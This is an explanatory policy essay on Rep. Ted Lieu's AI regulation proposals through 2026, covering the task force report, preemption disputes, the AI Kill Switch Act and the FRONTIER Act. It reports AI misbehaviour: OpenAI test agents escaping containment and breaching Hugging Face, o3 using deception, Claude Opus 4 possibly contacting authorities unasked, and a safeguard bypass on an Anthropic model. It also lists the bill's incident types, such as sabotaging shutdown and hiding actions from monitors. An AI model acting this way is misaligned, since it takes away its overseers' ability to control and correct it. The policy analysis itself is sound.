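Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the step-by-step approach but thought the report "completely punts" on preemption. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in May 2024, Connecticut had nearly done so, and Texas was considering one. Thierer argued that if states kept passing such laws, companies would face a patchwork of rules and the task force's light approach would hardly matter. He has a point, because the report asks Congress to move slowly but leaves the states free to act, which in practice lets them regulate first.

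Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union gave the best answer to Thierer. He wrote that federal law should be a floor on which states can build, because states have often developed protections before Congress did. A federal ceiling in 2024 would also have removed state protections and put little in their place, because the task force was proposing few binding federal rules. Thierer's case would be much stronger if Congress had already agreed on a national standard.

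Some advocates of stronger safety rules welcomed the report anyway. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy praised its support for standards, evaluations and research. Castro thought the chapter on preemption showed the benefits of a single national framework. People with opposing aims could each find something they wanted in the report, as they had in Lieu's commission bill.

### Lieu's position in 2024

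Lieu had not fully given up on a new regulator when the task force began. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an information sheet from his office updated that February, described his commission bill and left room for a regulatory body "that may be necessary". In the September interview, he treated checks before deployment as a real possibility. He also said that companies would do little work on AI safety because it "doesn't make a lot of money", and that a handful of them owned the computing power needed for the most advanced research. Both points are reasons for a larger government role, but he used them to argue for public research funding and did not mention an agency.

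Lieu's statement at the report's release was mostly about the difficulty of agreement. He said that finding consensus across party lines "is not easy", especially on something as complex as AI. Members, he said, had done their best with the information they had, but "we don’t know what we don’t know", and "this initial report is only the first step". Obernolte defended regulation by sector as the better system and criticized Europe's alternative, while Lieu presented the report as a "shared vision" and a starting point. In February 2025, Lieu endorsed the report in general terms, describing it as recommendations "for how we think we should have responsible AI innovation".

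Lieu does not appear to have publicly explained why he stopped calling for a dedicated agency. He neither repeated nor withdrew the proposal in these statements.

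## What Lieu has proposed since the report

Since the report, Lieu and Obernolte have tried to turn the task force's recommendations into law. Lieu has also proposed binding duties for developers of frontier models, a subject the report largely left open.

### Carrying out the report

Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act on April 27, 2026, sixteen months after the task force reported. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Under the bill, NIST would identify best practices for safety and transparency, researchers would get more access to shared resources, and federal agencies would update how they buy and use AI. The bill would also raise penalties for fraud and impersonation using AI, help victims of deepfakes, and support whistleblowers.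 Lieu told CNBC that the bill was "not designed to be controversial", in an interview his office republished as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

Lieu has proposed regulation by sector with better technical support. Standards for developers would be voluntary, and people who misuse AI would face tougher penalties.

Obernolte told the Ripon Society in February 2025 that the task force had written its report as a "checklist" for later Congresses. Progress on it has been slow. At an event on July 15, 2026, Lieu said he could not name "a single law passed this term by House Republican leadership" with any guardrails on AI, according to a story his office republished.

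That claim is wrong as stated. A legislative tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act, whose lead sponsors in both chambers were Republicans, makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. A second, smaller counterexample is arguably the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which made the Pentagon report waivers of its autonomous weapons policy.

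Lieu would have been right to say that Congress had imposed no safety duties on frontier model developers. The Take It Down Act regulates what people publish and what platforms leave online, not how companies train or test models.

### Disclosure of safety tests

Lieu had asked for such duties in June 2025. He wrote his Los Angeles Times op-ed, *AI isn't just standing by. It's doing things*, himself, but an AI agent found the newspaper's submission rules, drafted a pitch and sent the piece. He later said he had set up a new email account for the experiment because he could not predict what the agent would do with his real one.

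The op-ed cites tests that AI companies published. In one, Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4 model might contact the press or regulators if it believed a user was doing something egregiously immoral. In another, OpenAI's o3 model used deception to pursue aims its developer or user did not intend. Lieu argued that deception is troubling in a chatbot but dangerous in an agent, because an agent could empty someone's bank account.

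Lieu wanted Congress, at a minimum, to require companies that deploy large language models at scale to disclose their safety tests, the results and their security measures. This duty would apply however customers used the model, so it does not fit regulation by sector. He named no agency to enforce it. His wording covered only tests that companies "performed", so a company that tested very little would have little to disclose.

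Lieu also wanted a select committee, as Obernolte did, which could hold public hearings and question witnesses under oath. By September 2026, he and Bill Foster were leading a push for one with subpoena power, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Such a committee would investigate and help write laws but would not regulate anyone.

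In a TEDx talk in November 2025, Lieu called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible. He compared the situation to the 1930s, when more than 100 people died from a medicine containing antifreeze and Congress created the modern FDA (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Rep Lieu TEDx Talk*, 2025). The comparison supports stricter rules than Lieu has asked for. The 1938 law passed after those deaths required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, while his 2025 op-ed asked AI companies only to disclose their tests.

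In December 2025, Lieu said he was combining bipartisan proposals into a comprehensive bill that would require disclosure of testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). The announcement of the April 2026 bill lists no such requirement. Lieu appears to have left it out of the package with Obernolte and kept it for a bill of his own.

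### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) power over the most expensive commercial AI systems. DHS would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks and services such as the power grid.

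The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two main tests for coverage. The computing power used to develop the system would have to cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a website, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, so these thresholds may change.

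A covered company would have to maintain the ability to stop its system from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. It would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
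- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control

If DHS determined that an incident had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, it could order the company to respond in proportion, such as by suspending some accounts or shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and DHS would then check. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not pause the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

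Suppose company A's model took $150 million of computing to develop and earned $800 million last year. Company B's model took $400 million of computing but is new and earned only $300 million. Both models start hiding their actions from the software that monitors them. DHS orders company A to suspend its model, and the company refuses for ten days. The maximum fine is $20 million a day, so company A could owe $200 million, a quarter of the model's earnings last year. If the company had instead failed for ten days to maintain the ability to shut the model down, the maximum fine would be $2 million a day, or $20 million in total.

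DHS could not order company B to do anything under the bill, even though its model took far more computing and is misbehaving in the same way. CISA could extend the bill to cover the company by lowering the revenue threshold, but it would have to issue a rule to do so.

The Kill Switch Act falls between a dedicated AI agency and regulation by sector. It would create no new agency, but CISA would regulate frontier models regardless of the industry they are used in. CISA could write rules, subpoena documents, inspect companies and impose fines. It has expertise in cyberattacks, but judging whether a model is hiding its intentions requires different expertise, and the bill provides no money to hire people who have it.

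### Whether it would have covered the OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lieu opened his August op-ed supporting the bill, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), with this incident. The bill as written probably would not have covered the incident.

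One obstacle is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. DHS could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached another company's servers, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI described the episode as part of an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

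The revenue test is another obstacle, because one of the models involved was unreleased and OpenAI had earned nothing from selling it. Roll Call reports that the agent also used OpenAI's GPT, which might have given DHS authority over part of the system.

The exemption may fit poorly because the sponsors apparently drafted it before they could have read OpenAI's account of the breach. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before the bill's introduction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which would put the disclosure on July 21.

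A good reason to exempt tests is that developers deliberately provoke bad behavior to find and fix it, and might test less if every time they succeeded counted as an incident. But the exemption could end when a model affects systems outside the test, and the bill could cover models that companies use only internally. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

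### Critics of kill switches

In October 2026, Ted Lieu's office reposted a news story in which critics warned that kill-switch bills are more "political theater" than workable policy. According to the story, the bills appeal to voters but may face serious technical problems and leave open who pays for the damage. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified.

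Lieu's bill is clear about who decides but much vaguer about when, because its definition of a loss of control could cover almost any model that pursues an unintended goal, however harmless. Deciding what to turn off is also difficult. Hospitals and banks may depend on the same model as the customer whose agent has gone wrong, and a company can't switch off copies that someone else has stolen or downloaded. The bill does direct CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems when it writes the rules.

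The CyberScoop op-ed *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the switch to a 1993 government encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers soon found a flaw in the chip. The comparison is weak because Lieu's bill would not give officials a way into the model. Officials would send an order, and the company would carry it out on systems it already controls. The op-ed is more convincing when it calls revenue and computing power poor measures of danger, as company B shows.

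In the Senate, Kentucky Republican Rand Paul blocked a separate kill-switch bill from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, citing its risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt (2026) in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*.

In his August op-ed, Lieu used an episode from June to dispute the view that the government already has the tools it needs. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models after researchers at Amazon found a way around one model's safeguards. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu wrote that Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure".

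This is a good argument for having a procedure, but his bill would not have provided one in June. Under the bill, a person getting around a model's safeguards is a covered incident only if the model's conduct then causes deaths or damage on the scale the bill sets. Lieu said the bill would let DHS act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but its text allows an order only after an incident "has occurred". DHS could issue an order before anyone is hurt if a model hides its abilities, but not if someone has only discovered a new weakness.

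### The split with Obernolte over preemption

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft bill that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Lieu opposed it the same day. He co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI with Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, and their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Five days later, Lieu said he shared Trahan's sense of urgency but that "you have to build a consensus", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

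Lieu does not oppose preemption in principle. In December 2025 he called a patchwork of state laws "not ideal" but said that they "can't simply be replaced with nothing". In July 2026 he was still somewhat open to a ceiling if the federal standard was very strong, though he thought it "a little dangerous" because nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years. Broadband Breakfast, citing Bloomberg Government, reported that by November 9 he would reject any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling.

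If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, California could still require reports within three days if the federal law were a floor. A ceiling would keep the limit at 15 days everywhere, and only Congress or a federal agency could change it if it proved too slow. Lieu's worry about the speed of AI is therefore a strong argument against a ceiling.

A drawback of a floor, however, is that the industry could face rules from both the federal government and 50 states. Lieu asked the industry in November which of the two it wanted. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports Obernolte and Trahan, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases.

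In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write safety rules for frontier developers and license the organizations that audit the largest ones. Obernolte defended regulation by sector in 2024, but this office is closer to a dedicated AI agency than anything in Lieu's bills. Its emergency powers also differ from those in the Kill Switch Act:

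| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues an order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Models covered | Over $100 million in computing and at least $500 million in revenue the previous year | Trained with more than 10^26 calculations |
| When | After a covered incident | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Unreleased models in internal use | Probably not covered | Covered |
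| Largest fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, with up to 10 years in prison for willful violations |
| State laws on AI safety | Left in place | Partly overridden |

The FRONTIER Act therefore fits Lieu's examples better. It could apply to an unreleased model, and it would let the government act before an incident. But its threshold is high. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified.

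The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. Lieu's bill does not refer to it, so if Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could challenge some DHS orders as invalid.

The dispute over preemption may be narrowing. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones "to create a federal floor". Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not released the text. Lieu is drafting "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" that would also set a floor. If the bill makes testing compulsory, someone will have to judge the tests, and the bill will go further than his 2025 op-ed.

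### A Department of AI and the next Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, proposed a far larger federal role. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Reason objects that the ban would reach systems people already use.

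This department would be a dedicated AI agency, but with a different purpose from the one Lieu proposed in 2023. He wanted that agency to write rules for AI that companies would continue to build, and he still wants companies to build AI. In his August op-ed, he compares the kill switch to brakes, which "let cars go fast". How strict the rules are is also separate from who enforces them, since Congress could create a department with weak powers or give CISA strong ones.

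Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current term ends in January 2027. Otherwise it will lapse, and he will have to reintroduce it. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. His election as caucus chair makes him the fourth-ranking House Democrat and gives him more influence over which bills come up next year. He had promised that by the end of 2026 his commission would give Jeffries an AI framework for a Democratic majority.

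Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump threatened before the election to veto their bills (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Lieu will probably still need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.
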